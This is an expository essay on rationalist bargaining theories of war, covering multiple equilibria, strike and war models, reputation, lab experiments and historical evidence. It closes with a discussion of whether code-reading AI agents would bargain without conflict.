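In the known-cost version of Fearon's 1998 model, two states can hold out for years even though neither hides anything and either deal would last. This looks like a separate cause of conflict from hidden information and commitment problems. Powell recognises only those two causes, and thinks a wasteful equilibrium explains little unless we know why anyone would play it. The dispute is whether rational, fully informed parties could end up in such an equilibrium and stay there.

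### A strike that both sides could avoid

Economists have asked the same question about strikes. *Striking for a Bargain between Two Completely Informed Agents* (Fernandez and Glazer, 1991) models a union and a firm that negotiate a wage over many periods. In each period without a deal, the union decides whether to strike. Both sides are rational and know everything about each other, yet in some equilibria the union strikes for several periods before they agree. Fernandez and Glazer thought this result had implications for tariff wars, debt negotiations and wars in general.

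An invented example shows how this can happen. The firm earns 1 per period and pays the union 0.2 under the old contract, which stays in force during the talks. In any period with a strike, both earn nothing. The two sides take turns proposing a wage, and each values income next period at 0.9 times the same income now. In what follows, a payoff of 0.2 is worth as much as an income of 0.2 in every period.

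The game has two very different peaceful equilibria:

- *The old wage.* If both sides expect the union never to strike, the firm has no reason to pay more, and the wage stays at 0.2.
- *The high wage.* The union strikes whenever the firm refuses its offer, but keeps working when it refuses the firm's offer. Let w be the wage the union proposes and v the wage the firm proposes. A firm that refuses w earns nothing this period and pays v afterwards, so 1 − w = 0.9(1 − v). A union that refuses v works for 0.2 this period and gets w afterwards, so v = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9w. The solution is w = 0.621 and v = 0.579.

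Striking costs the union a period's wage, so it needs a reason to carry out the threat. If it strikes, it can expect 0.579 from the next period on, which is worth 0.521 today. If it fails to strike when it should, both sides conclude that it never will, and it keeps getting 0.2. In general, the union will carry out the threat if the old wage is no more than the square of the discount factor, here 0.81, so an impatient or already well-paid union would not.

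Suppose the firm makes the first offer, and both sides expect four periods of strikes followed by a wage of one third. The union's payoff is 0.9⁴ × 1/3 = 0.219, and the firm's is 0.437. If the union stops striking early, both sides move to the old-wage equilibrium and the union gets 0.2. If the firm makes a serious offer early, both sides move to the high-wage equilibrium and the firm gets 0.421. Neither gains by departing from the plan, although both would do better by agreeing at once to a wage of one third, which would give the union 0.333 and the firm 0.667.

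Faster offers do not remove the strike. Fernandez and Glazer (1989), in a working paper of the same title, show that strikes can still take up real time. In the example, even with very frequent offers, the two sides can waste up to 40% of the total value, which is equivalent to a strike of about five years at a discount rate of 10% a year.

Economists call the deliberate destruction of value *money burning*, and Avery and Zemsky (1994) examined its connection with multiple equilibria in *Money Burning and Multiple Equilibria in Bargaining*. The strike example requires that a party be able to destroy value between offers, whereas Rubinstein's players can only wait. The party must also expect worse terms later if it doesn't destroy value, because otherwise it would not accept the loss.

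### From strikes to wars

Branislav Slantchev applied this reasoning to states in *The Power to Hurt* (2003). In his model, two states know everything about each other, bargain over a settlement, and can hurt each other while they bargain. He chose assumptions that favour peace, namely that fighting benefits neither state and that a peaceful equilibrium exists. The argument has four steps.

1. Because the states can hurt each other, many peaceful settlements are equilibria, including some that are very bad for one side.
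2. If a state departs from the expected course of play, both can move to the settlement that is worst for that state.
3. This threat can hold them to a course on which they fight for a while and then settle. A state that offers reasonable terms too early expects its opponent to respond by insisting on much harsher ones.
4. Each state keeps fighting as long as its share of the later settlement, after the losses from fighting, is worth at least as much as its worst settlement now.

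Suppose the worst peaceful settlement gives either state 0.30, including anything it saves by ceasing to fight. Both expect to split the stake evenly in the end, and each period of fighting consumes that period's entire value. With a discount factor of 0.95, nine periods of fighting leave each state with 0.5 × 0.95⁹ = 0.315. Ten leave it with 0.299, which is less than the worst settlement, so the states can fight for at most nine periods. If the worst settlement gave each state 0.45, they could fight for only two. A state that can do little damage cannot push its opponent into a very bad settlement, so Slantchev concluded that losing the ability to hurt the enemy is a major reason to stop fighting, even without a military victory.

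Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, attribute this behaviour to fear of early settlement. They list failure to coordinate on an efficient equilibrium as an explanation for war distinct from the commitment problem caused by shifting power.

### Why not switch to a better equilibrium?

In both examples, the parties can see an immediate deal that they would both prefer to fighting, so we might expect them to adopt it if they can talk. Theorists call an equilibrium *renegotiation-proof* if the parties never reach a point where another equilibrium would be better for one of them and no worse for the other. The four-period strike fails this test at the outset. The threats that sustain it pass, because each is a settlement without a strike, and the side it favours would refuse to give it up.

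Leventoğlu and Slantchev accept the objection and apply the stricter test to their own model of war. In the model, two states can fight a series of battles, and a surprise attack gives a temporary advantage. Peace lasts only if each state expects a surprise attack to bring a long and costly war. Under the stricter test, that threat is no longer believable, because a long war hurts both states and they would want to stop it early.

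For example, suppose each state has seven units of resources. In a battle, each state loses one unit, and there is a 30% chance that one of them collapses, in which case the survivor takes everything that remains. In a surprise attack, only the victim can collapse. If the states would make peace after one battle, a surprise attack is worth 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 6 = 7.8 units, more than the seven the attacker already has. If the states would instead fight until one collapsed, a surprise attack would be worth only about 5.7 units, and neither state would attack.

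Under Leventoğlu and Slantchev's conditions, threats of a fight to the finish could keep the peace between states with up to 11 units each. If we allow only renegotiation-proof threats, states with seven or more units each always fight. Two states that start with nine units each fight three battles, unless one collapses first, and make peace once each is down to six. The ability to leave a bad equilibrium therefore removes some wars and causes others. The new wars result from a commitment problem, since neither state can bind itself to a long punishment.

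The objection also assumes that the parties can discuss a switch without penalty. In Slantchev's equilibrium, a state's opponent will punish it for proposing the better deal. The proposal helps only if both sides treat it as a suggestion to switch together. Dutta (2023), in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, uses renegotiation-proofness to represent bargainers who are familiar with each other. These bargainers agree immediately, but his model also has equilibria with delay. On this reading, the objection is stronger for long-standing negotiating partners than for governments that rarely talk to each other.

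Not all theorists accept that players will reach an equilibrium simply because it is better for everyone. The economist Eddie Dekel studied bargaining with simultaneous offers and found that, when players are patient enough, both prefer some equilibria to every outcome that passes a demanding test of stability. He took this as a reason to doubt the practice of focusing on the equilibria that players like best.

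### A small chance of a stubborn opponent

One answer to Powell's demand for a theory of selection is to make each party slightly unsure about the other. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) starts from a model like Rubinstein's but adds a small chance that either party is stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and refuses anything less. A rational party can imitate a stubborn one.

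If both parties can make offers often, the outcome does not depend on the timing of their offers. A party that proposes a compromise reveals that it isn't stubborn, and then gives in almost at once to an opponent that may still be stubborn. Each party therefore either repeats its original demand or concedes completely. In 1998, Fearon regarded the restriction to two deals as probably his strongest assumption, and this result gives a reason for it.

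Suppose A and B each demand 0.6 of something worth 1, so whoever concedes gets 0.4. Both discount the future at 10% a year. Without stubborn types, this is Fearon's known-cost model with discounting as the only loss from waiting. Each side concedes at a rate of 0.10 × 0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 0.2 per year. The game has many equilibria because one side may also concede at the start, with any probability.

Now suppose each party has a 1% chance of being stubborn. The longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn, and after 23 years at this rate of concession only stubborn parties would remain. In equilibrium, A and B must reach that point at the same moment. If A reached it first, a rational B would give in then. A rational A would foresee this and stop conceding just before, which contradicts the steady rate. The need to reach that point together fixes the probability of a concession at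 the start and leaves only one equilibrium.

Levin (2006), in notes also titled *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives formulas for that probability. If B is slightly less patient than A and discounts at 12%, then A concedes at a rate of 0.24 and B at 0.20. B would take longer to prove itself stubborn, so it has to make up the difference by sometimes giving in at once:

| Chance that each party is stubborn | Chance that B concedes at once |
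|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 54% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% |

Abreu and Gul prove that delay disappears as the chance of stubbornness falls to zero if the parties can imitate many different stubborn types, because a party with a more modest demand has the stronger position. In the limit, the shares are inversely proportional to the parties' discount rates, which gives A 0.545 in the example with unequal patience. The table shows how slowly delay can disappear. But if A and B are equally patient and can imitate only the demand for 0.6, neither is the weaker party, so neither concedes at the start, and they lose 20% of the total value on average, however small the chance of stubbornness.

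Abreu and Gul distinguish doubt about the other party's bargaining posture from doubt about "fundamentals" such as costs and valuations. Posture is still formally private information, since each party knows whether it is stubborn and the other does not. Whether this information causes the delay depends on what would happen without it. In Rubinstein's game, fully informed players agree at once, so the private information is the cause. In a standoff between two fixed demands, removing the private information restores the full set of equilibria, including long standoffs, so the information was only selecting one of them.

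The selection also depends on how the stubborn types behave. Later theorists have found that if stubborn parties can choose their own opening demand, any feasible division is again possible for the rational ones. A negotiator would then need to know which kinds of stubbornness the other side considers possible, and both sides' expectations would have to match on this too.

### When armies fight without making offers

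Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, asked why armies often fight for months or years without either side making an offer that the other might accept. In his model, a government faces rebels who know whether they are strong or weak. The government can never defeat strong rebels, but may defeat weak ones in any period of war. It can also change its offer at any time. If weak rebels accept poor terms, they reveal their weakness and the government cuts the offer further, which economists call the *ratchet effect*. Weak rebels therefore copy strong ones, and the government can find out which it faces only by fighting.

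Suppose the disputed revenue is worth 1 a year and war leaves each side with 0.3. The discount rate is 5% a year, and weak rebels survive for two years on average. If the government thinks the rebels are 90% likely to be weak, it will fight for up to eight years before making a serious offer. By Fearon's formula, the war lasts 2.6 years on average. The average is still about two years even if the government is almost certain that the rebels are weak.

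This war depends on both hidden information and a commitment problem. If the government could commit to an offer the rebels had accepted, the fighting would shrink towards nothing as offers became more frequent. Fearon's 1995 article had separated the two explanations sharply, but he later concluded that theorists should not draw too sharp a distinction between them.

Fearon's model also has many equilibria. If the government knew that the rebels were strong, the rebels could receive anything from 0.3 to 0.7 a year in equilibrium. Fearon mostly sets this range aside by assuming that both sides expect the lowest figure, though he later considers others. Suppose the government thinks the rebels are only 10% likely to be weak. If both sides expect strong rebels to get 0.3, the government would fight only if that chance were above 13%, so it settles at once. If both expect strong rebels to get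 0.4, the threshold falls to 7.5%, and in one equilibrium the government fights for up to seven and a half months before settling. The private information and the lack of commitment are the same in both cases, so whether there is a war depends on which settlement the two sides expect.

### Wasteful equilibria and mismatch

The strike and Slantchev's war are wasteful equilibria, in which the parties correctly expect the fighting, whereas in a mismatch each side wrongly expects the other to give way.

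| If the parties could... | Wasteful equilibrium | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| see each other's strategy | No change, because their expectations are already correct | Avoids the fight if one side can still change its demand |
| move together to a better equilibrium | Ends the fighting if they agree where to move | No help until they notice that their expectations differ |
| bind themselves to any deal they sign | No change in the strike example, where the wage deal is already binding | No change, because they never reach a deal |

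Powell's objection therefore applies to wasteful equilibria but not to mismatch, since nobody in a mismatch has chosen an equilibrium that is worse for both. The last row also shows a limit to the common reply that binding agreements would remove fights of this kind. In the strike example, if the firm offered a binding wage of one third on the first day, the union would refuse it, because after such an offer it expects 0.579. To prevent the strike, the two sides would need to reach a binding agreement about how to bargain before the bargaining began, and they could disagree about its terms too.

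Mismatch faces the different objection that capable parties should not hold such mistaken beliefs. Harsanyi's view that rational people with the same information assign the same probabilities would rule out most mismatches if it also covered beliefs about strategies. But two governments can share every fact about their armies and the costs of war and still have no common reason to expect one division over another. A mismatch may only delay a deal if each government can withdraw its demand after hearing the other's, but it may lead to war if each has already sent troops across the border.

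### If nothing were hidden and every deal held

If both parties know each other's strength, costs and preferences, and any deal they sign will hold, Fearon's 1995 explanations, as Powell revised them, give no reason for war. The parties can still end up in a wasteful equilibrium if they can hurt each other while they talk and neither can safely propose a way out. They can also make incompatible demands if each has to commit to a demand before knowing the other's. In this limited sense, having many possible agreements is a separate cause of conflict.

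The case that many possible agreements can cause war by themselves is weaker if "full information" includes knowledge of the other side's strategy, since that would prevent most mismatches. But such knowledge is hard to share without giving one side an advantage. If B sees that A has irrevocably demanded 0.70 of the territory, B's best choice is to accept 0.30. Each side therefore wants to commit first, and both may try at once.

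In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model of this problem, two parties announce demands and may later face a penalty for backing down. According to Dutta's summary of the results, there are usually equilibria without disagreement if the penalty is likely to be large. If a large penalty is unlikely, disagreement occurs, and when the probability is low enough, every equilibrium carries some risk of it. A likely reason is that taking a firm stand is less risky when the other side can probably still back down, so both parties do it. Being able to keep promises after a deal does not prevent this, because the parties take these stands before they have a deal.

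## What wars and experiments show about the causes

Hidden information, commitment problems and multiple equilibria can each lead rational parties to fight, but we can't learn from the models how often each one does. Historical cases rarely let us identify which problem caused a war, because most disputes involve several at once. In 1914, for example, Germany hid how strongly it backed Austria and also feared Russia's growing army. A laboratory experiment can vary one problem at a time.

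### Shifting power in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, designed experiments to separate the effects of private information and the commitment problem. The commitment problem made subjects fight much more often. When power was about to shift, adding private information did not significantly change how often they fought.

This supports Powell's emphasis on commitment, but it does not show that private information is harmless. If a coming shift in power already gives many pairs a reason to fight, private information can cause fewer additional fights. It might matter more when power is stable.

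Quek compared the laboratory results with Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941 and found them consistent. The United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and was building a much larger fleet, so Japan could expect to be weaker if it waited, like the declining state in Fearon's model of preventive war. This single case shows that the mechanism can operate outside a laboratory, but not how common it is. Other scholars have blamed the decision on Japan's mistaken belief that the Americans would not fight for long.

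Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, tested the commitment problem with 230 students in Nanjing, using a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offers a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight in either stage ends the game and cancels any earlier division. The winner takes all 20 tokens, and each player pays 5 tokens for fighting. Only the declining player can start a fight, so fear of attack can't be a reason to fight.

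In the baseline version, the declining player wins with probability 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting at once is worth 0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11 tokens on average. Fighting later is worth 0.3 × 20 − 5 = 1 token, so a rising player who has already given 1 token or more has no reason to give anything in the second stage. The declining player can count on at most 10 tokens from peace, so it should fight at once.

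Two other versions remove the problem. One lowers the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage to 0.7, which makes an immediate fight worth 9 tokens to that player, and the rising player can offer that much straight away. The other keeps the chance at 0.8 but makes the rising player's promise for the second stage binding, so a total offer of 11 tokens becomes credible.

| Version | Subjects | Predicted first-stage fights | Observed first-stage fights |
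|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, promises not binding | 80 | 100% | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift, promises not binding | 80 | 0% | 41.0% |
| Large shift, promises binding | 70 | 0% | 44.3% |

The smaller shift reduced fighting by 15.6 percentage points (p = 0.004), and binding promises reduced it by 12.3 points (p = 0.007). Chance would not easily explain either reduction, but both were far smaller than the fall from 100% to zero that the theory predicts.

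The players' other choices give better support for the mechanism. In the baseline version, rising players offered an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage and 0.47 in the second, so they kept nearly everything once they were strong. Non-binding announcements about the second stage had no measurable effect on declining players. When rising players offered all 10 tokens in the first stage, declining players still fought in that stage 46.8% of the time if a large shift was coming, and 25.1% of the time if the shift was smaller. The difference was less clear when the first offer was below 9 tokens, which was too little in either version.

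Some fights had nothing to do with commitment. A quarter of declining players in the smaller-shift version turned down a certain 10 tokens for a fight worth 9 on average. In the second stage of the baseline game, declining players fought 11% of the time, although fighting was worth 1 token and no rising player's two offers came to less than 3. Abbink and colleagues suggest that these players cared enough about fairness to give up tokens for it. Other players may have avoided fighting because they disliked risk. An immediate fight in the baseline game wins 15 tokens with probability 0.8 and loses 5 otherwise, so a cautious player might well prefer a certain 10.

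Being able to make binding promises did not ensure that players agreed on how much to promise. Rising players still offered less than 11 tokens in total 42.2% of the time. Declining players fought 59.8% of the time after these offers, compared with 31.8% when the total was 11 or more. Offering less than 11 was a poor gamble, because a rising player who promised 11 tokens could keep 9 but expected to lose 1 in a fight.

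Preventive wars were also less common when Abbink and colleagues let players exchange messages before each round or kept them in fixed pairs. These wars almost disappeared when fighting cost 9 tokens and the first offer was large enough, and they became more likely when fighting cost 1 token. But costlier fighting should discourage war under nearly every explanation, so the result on costs is weak evidence for any one of them over the others.

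The students earned about US$10 on average, and no experiment can reproduce the stakes of a war. Small stakes do not by themselves invalidate the results, because the models depend on the relative size of the payoffs, not their absolute size. The difference in how decisions are made is harder to dismiss, since a student decides alone in a few minutes, while a government has advisers, rivals and months of correspondence.

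### Hidden strength and stubborn opponents

In *The Compromise Game*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2009) studied a game in which two players, each knowing only their own strength, choose whether to fight or compromise. If either fights, the stronger player gets a high payoff and the weaker a low one. If both compromise, each gets a payoff in between. In the only equilibrium, the players always fight.

An invented version shows why. Suppose each player's strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and winning pays 1, losing 0 and compromise 0.4. A player's choice matters only if the other compromises. If everyone were willing to compromise, a player stronger than 0.4 would beat more than 40% of opponents and would do better to fight. Only players below 0.4 would then compromise, but anyone above 0.16 would beat more than 40% of them, so players between 0.16 and 0.4 would fight too. The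 cutoff falls to 0.064 at the next step and eventually to zero.

Carrillo and Palfrey's subjects compromised often. They fought more when the payoff from compromise was lower, and players who moved first fought less than those who moved second. The effect of the payoff makes sense if people follow the reasoning for only a few steps. In the invented version, after two steps, only players below 0.16 are willing to compromise. If the compromise payoff were 0.8, everyone below 0.64 would still be willing after two steps. Fights would then occur in 59% of pairs instead of 97%, although the equilibrium is the same.

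The experiment counts against the idea that hidden strength reliably produces as much conflict as the equilibrium predicts. It is weaker evidence about Fearon's explanation, because the players cannot adjust their offers. Fearon claims that some division would satisfy both parties if they knew each other's strength. Carrillo and Palfrey's game has no such division, so the stronger player would still fight for the high payoff if strengths were public.

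Delay can also come from doubt about whether an opponent will ever give way. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's model in the laboratory by introducing bargainers who never change their demand. As the model predicts, ordinary subjects copied them to appear stubborn. But subjects made aggressive demands more often than the model predicts, and their standoffs lasted longer than it predicts.

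The imitation is good evidence that people will hold out to build a reputation even when they could afford to concede. It does not show how they would choose among equilibria on their own, because the experimenters decided which stubborn demands were possible. Later experiments also gave subjects an outside option, which reduced imitation and produced timely agreements only when subjects shared a belief about what counts as stubborn behaviour. Subjects took the outside option too often, so they wasted as much value as before. The need for a shared belief is close to the equilibrium selection problem, because a demand can signal stubbornness only if the other party reads it that way.

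### How wars start, last and end

*Exploring the Bargaining Model of War* (Reiter 2003) reviews a model that treats the start, conduct and end of a war as parts of one bargaining process. The length of a war is therefore useful evidence about its cause. As Powell argued about civil wars, fighting reveals each side's strength, so a war that lasts for years is more likely to be caused by a commitment problem.

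Fighting can quickly reveal an opponent's strength if battles are informative. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be strong or weak, and a strong B wins 70% of battles while a weak one wins 30%. Each B victory multiplies the odds that B is strong by 7/3, so after three in a row, A should be 93% sure that B is strong. Rebels who avoid open battle reveal less, and in Fearon's 2007 model they have a reason to hide their weakness. A long war therefore does not by itself rule out hidden information as a cause.

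In *Why Do Some Civil Wars Last So Much Longer Than Others?* (2004), Fearon compared more than 120 civil wars since 1945. Coups and popular revolutions usually ended quickly. The longest wars often involved a minority in an outlying region fighting settlers from the majority group, or rebels who could sell drugs or gems. Fearon explained the regional wars by a commitment problem. A government that is temporarily weak may offer a region self-rule, but it will want to take back control when it recovers, so the rebels may prefer to fight while they have the advantage. The pattern fits this account, but the type of war is only indirect evidence of whether the rebels distrusted the government's promises. Drug money, for example, could prolong a war by funding the rebels.

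Reiter's book *How Wars End* (2009) looks more directly at leaders' reasons, examining more than twenty decisions about whether to seek terms in wars that include the American Civil War, the two world wars and the Korean War. If information were all that mattered, governments should lower their demands after defeats, but some did not. In 1940, Britain refused to explore terms with Germany after the fall of France, partly because its leaders did not expect Hitler to keep any agreement. Such records can show that a government thought about broken promises, but they are weaker evidence that it would have settled if it had trusted its enemy.

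Alex Weisiger, in *Logics of War* (2013), argued that commitment problems caused by declining power explain the longest and deadliest wars between states, whereas wars that begin with hidden information tend to be shorter and more limited. Because of this difference in length, anyone who studied only long wars would greatly overestimate how often commitment problems cause war. Suppose 100 wars start, 50 from commitment problems and 50 from hidden information. If a tenth of the remaining commitment wars and half of the remaining information wars end each year, about 95% of the wars still going after five years will be commitment wars.

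Evidence on how wars start is more mixed. Abbink and colleagues cite Graham Allison's count of 16 modern cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one, 12 of which ended in war. The count depends on which rivalries Allison included, and a rapid change in power also makes strength harder to judge. Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* found that only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 were clearly pre-emptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War, and the 1967 war between Israel and its neighbours. This supports Fearon's doubt that first-strike advantages often leave states without any stable deal.

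### Why mismatch is hard to observe

None of these field studies measures mismatch. To find it, a historian would need to know what each government demanded, what it would have accepted, and why it expected the other to give way. Governments usually record what they demanded and sometimes what they expected, but less often why they expected it.

Suppose A demands 0.70 of the territory, B refuses, and they fight. A's papers show that it expected B to back down. A may have misjudged B's resolve. If war costs B only 0.05, B expects 0.35 from fighting and rationally refuses the 0.30 on offer. Alternatively, A may have judged B's payoffs correctly but misjudged its strategy. If war costs B 0.15, as A believed, B expects only 0.25 from fighting and would rather accept 0.30, but it has already committed itself to demanding 0.45 because it expected A to concede.

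The two cases look alike once the war begins, because B fights in both and its leaders have good reason to claim afterwards that they would never have accepted A's terms. The clearest evidence of mismatch would be private records showing that both governments correctly judged each other's costs, that each thought the other would rather concede than fight, and that each then committed itself to a position it could not back down from.

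The length of a war also doesn't help much in identifying its cause. If the two sides can still withdraw their demands, a war over incompatible demands may end soon after both discover the mismatch. A statistical study would probably attribute such a war to hidden information, since the fighting stopped once the sides learned more about each other. Disputes that begin with incompatible demands and end in a quick compromise may never appear in a list of wars.

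An experiment can avoid these difficulties by asking players to forecast each other's demands before they commit to their own. If both know each other's payoffs and each wrongly forecasts that the other will concede, the experimenter can see the mismatch between their expectations. Studies of how people use focal points to avoid such failures help here, but most concern coordination between individuals rather than decisions about war.

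### Does the theory leave war to chance?

In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Erik Gartzke argued that if hidden information causes war, scholars cannot expect to predict which disputes will end in fighting. Governments can usually observe anything a scholar can observe in advance, and they will adjust their demands to it, so only what they could not observe is left to cause the war.

In the earlier example of a demand that risks war, A demands 0.85 without knowing whether B's cost of war is 0.05 or 0.25. An observer with the same information as A can only put the probability of war at one half. If public data revealed B's cost, A would use them to choose a demand B would accept, and the war would not happen.

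Gartzke's argument limits what the theory can predict more than what it can explain. In the example, both sides know A's cost of fighting. If that cost rose above 0.15, A would make the safe demand and the risk of war would fall from 50% to zero. The theory can therefore predict which kinds of dispute are more likely to end in war, much as an insurer can predict which drivers will have more accidents without knowing who will crash on a given day. Historians can also explain more than observers could at the time, because archives reveal what each government was hiding.

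The argument is also weaker against commitment problems, because in the two-period model of preventive war everyone can see the coming shift in power and predict the attack. The argument does apply to the mixed equilibrium of the insist-or-concede game, where chance decides whether war occurs. If wars start this way, better data on armies and interests will not help us predict which crises will end in war.

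### When experts disagree about the same facts

In *Rationalist Explanations for War?* (2000), Jonathan Kirshner questioned whether hidden information is needed to explain why states disagree about their chances of winning. War is so complicated that experts can study the same facts and reach different conclusions. If so, two governments could share all their military secrets and still both expect to win.

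Fearon, following Harsanyi, did not regard such disagreement as fully rational. On this view, a government that learned its rival's experts disagreed with its own would have to ask what those experts knew that it did not. Kirshner's objection is strongest if rational people can start from different assumptions about how wars work, because they might still disagree after exchanging facts.

The disagreement must also be large enough to outweigh the costs of war. With costs of 0.10 and 0.15, the states' estimates of their own chances of winning must add up to more than 1.25 before the bargaining range appears to vanish. Experts could plausibly disagree by that much. If the war would cost each side half the value of the stake, the estimates would have to add up to more than 2, which is impossible. Honest disagreement about who would win therefore explains wars with low expected costs better than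 wars that everyone expects to be ruinous.

Kirshner's argument also makes mismatch more plausible. If capable experts with the same facts can disagree about the outcome of a war, they can surely disagree about what a foreign government will demand. If someone rejects mismatch because rational parties should share beliefs, they have to explain why those parties would agree about each other's strategies but not about the war.

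### Leaders with their own reasons to fight

Another objection is that Fearon studies states, although leaders decide on war. Leaders may gain from victory in ways their citizens do not, while others suffer most of the losses. Fearon set aside wars that start for this reason in 1995.

Suppose victory would give A's leader the whole territory and secure the leader's hold on office, worth another 0.30. If the leader bears none of the cost of war, fighting is worth 0.6 × 1.30 = 0.78 to the leader. B will concede at most 0.75 to avoid fighting, so no division of the territory satisfies them both. If the leader had to bear A's full cost of 0.10, war would be worth only 0.68, and both would accept any division that gave A between 0.68 and 0.75. *Political Bias and War* (2007), by Matthew Jackson and Massimo Morelli, develops a general version of this argument and finds that a leader who receives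 a larger share of the gains than of the costs may prefer war even when the two countries can make payments to each other.

Hein Goemans's *War and Punishment* (2000) connects leaders' interests to the length of the First World War. Goemans argued that the German government expected severe punishment at home even for a modest defeat, so it had little to lose by fighting on for a victory large enough to satisfy the public. It therefore raised its aims when the news from the front was bad, whereas a simple learning model would predict that it would lower them. Powell pointed out that domestic rivals cannot commit to compensating such a leader. Because this commitment problem is inside the country, two foreign governments bargaining over territory may be unable to solve it.

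Psychology can make people fight more or less than theory predicts. In Abbink and colleagues' game, some players fought even when they could expect only to lose money by it. In Carrillo and Palfrey's, many compromised when equilibrium theory said they should fight. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* (2010) argued that hidden information and commitment problems explain only part of the Iraq War of 2003, because both governments made poor use of the information they had. Saddam Hussein doubted American threats for too long, and American leaders gave too little thought to the cost of governing Iraq after victory. In a model, errors like these can look like private information, but they need different remedies, because better evidence achieves little if a leader will ignore it.

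### Which cause has the best support

Commitment problems have the best support at present. Experimenters have created them and reduced fighting by weakening them, and historians have found leaders who feared that an enemy would grow stronger or break its word. However, the laboratory effects are smaller than the theory predicts, and the field evidence explains why wars continue better than it explains why they begin.

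Hidden information probably matters more at the start of wars than in their later years, and studies of long wars would tend to miss this. Quek's null result calls for caution only where power is also shifting. A fairer comparison would keep power stable, let players adjust their offers, and vary only whether they know each other's costs.

Mismatch is the least tested of the causes. Few cases are documented, but that is weak evidence against it because the usual records would make such a war look like a misjudgement of resolve. Nobody has shown that it causes many wars, and claims about its importance rest mainly on models and constructed examples.

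## Would more capable agents agree more reliably?

Governments cannot directly observe what other governments know or intend, and few of their promises are binding. AI agents might be less limited in both respects. If A can inspect B's code, B can hide less from A, and if B cannot change that code later, it will have to keep its promises. Both abilities would weaken the causes of war that Fearon described in 1995, but researchers disagree about whether they would also prevent mismatch.

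The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others expect sufficiently capable agents to reason in similar ways, refuse threats and settle on fair terms. Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, think such agents could still commit to incompatible demands.

### Programs that read each other

A *conditional commitment* is a binding policy whose action depends on the other party's policy. A *program* is a conditional commitment written as code that the other party can read.

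Two programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once if each reads the other's code before it moves. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. If both do, both get 3. A player who switches to any other program will face a defector and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Comparing code line by line is fragile, since a stray space would make both programs defect. Later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

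This method leaves the insist-or-concede game with infinitely many equilibria. Suppose A submits a program that checks whether B's code is identical to its own. If it is, the program tosses a weighted coin that picks A's preferred deal with probability w. If not, it insists. When both submit this program, A expects 0.55 + 0.15w and B expects 0.45 − 0.15w. If either party switched to a different program, the other's program would insist, leaving A with at most 0.55 if A switched, or B with at most 0.30 if B did. Neither gains by switching, so every value of w gives an equilibrium. But if A's program has w = 0.6 and B's has w = 0.5, the codes differ, both insist, and the result is war.

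Even the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation is the obvious target, can become a bargaining problem if the players can randomize together, as DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). One player could hold out for a program that lets it defect against a cooperator 10% of the time. That would give it 3.1 and the other player 2.7, which is still better for both than mutual defection.

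### The case for convergence

Yudkowsky's argument draws on *logical decision theory*. An agent that follows this theory chooses as if it were deciding the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including in other agents and in their predictions of it. Two copies of such an agent would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma even if neither could see the other's move, because each would reason that the other will make the same choice.

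The theory also gives an agent a reason to resist threats. If others can predict that an agent will give in to threats, they have a reason to threaten it. If they can predict that it won't, they gain nothing by threatening it, and carrying out the threat would leave them worse off. This reasoning applies only to actions others take to influence the agent. A bank that repossesses a house after missed payments is protecting its own interests, so ignoring its warning would be a mistake.

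When two parties honestly disagree about what is fair, flatly refusing any offer that seems unfair can leave both with nothing. Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* therefore recommends a rule that Yudkowsky devised for the *ultimatum game*. In this game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the sum is $10 and the responder considers $5 fair. If the proposer offers only $4, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then expects slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so it would do better to offer an even split. Under the same rule, the responder still accepts an offer of $1 about 55% of the time.

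We can extend the rule to the territorial dispute, where A gets 0.50 from war. If B thinks A's fair share is 0.625, it should accept a larger demand with a probability just below:

(A's fair share − A's war payoff) ÷ (A's demand − A's war payoff)

This is 62.5% for a demand of 0.70 (0.125 ÷ 0.20) and 50% for a demand of 0.75. B's response does not depend on when A made its demand or how firmly A has committed to it, so A gains nothing by committing first. Samin concludes that advanced agents would usually coordinate and would almost never race to commit.

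The rule leaves some risk of war between parties that are both trying to be fair. If A sincerely believes it deserves 0.65, B will refuse about 17% of the time, rising to more than 37% if A believes it deserves 0.70. One commenter on Samin's post argued that in complex negotiations, where ideas of fairness may differ greatly, the rule could be almost as wasteful as never giving in. An agent that updated its idea of fairness after repeated refusals would reduce the waste, but others might be able to exploit it.

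### Can one side make the other adapt?

Other commenters asked how the rule handles opponents that do not respond to incentives. A driver should swerve to avoid a boulder. But an agent that swerves for boulders gives others a reason to act like boulders, for example by sending a representative with no authority to negotiate. Samin replied that the agent should swerve only for boulders that nobody put there to influence it. To do this, the agent must know why its opponent is inflexible.

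Repeated offers cause another difficulty. If B applies the rule separately to each offer, a proposer can start by asking for $9 of the $10. If B refuses, which happens about half the time, the proposer can then offer an even split. The proposer therefore expects about $7 overall. Samin suggested rejecting all early offers and applying the rule only to a final one. The commenter who raised the problem replied that parties sometimes have good reasons to improve an offer, such as learning more about what the goods are worth, and that B can't always tell these from a tactic.

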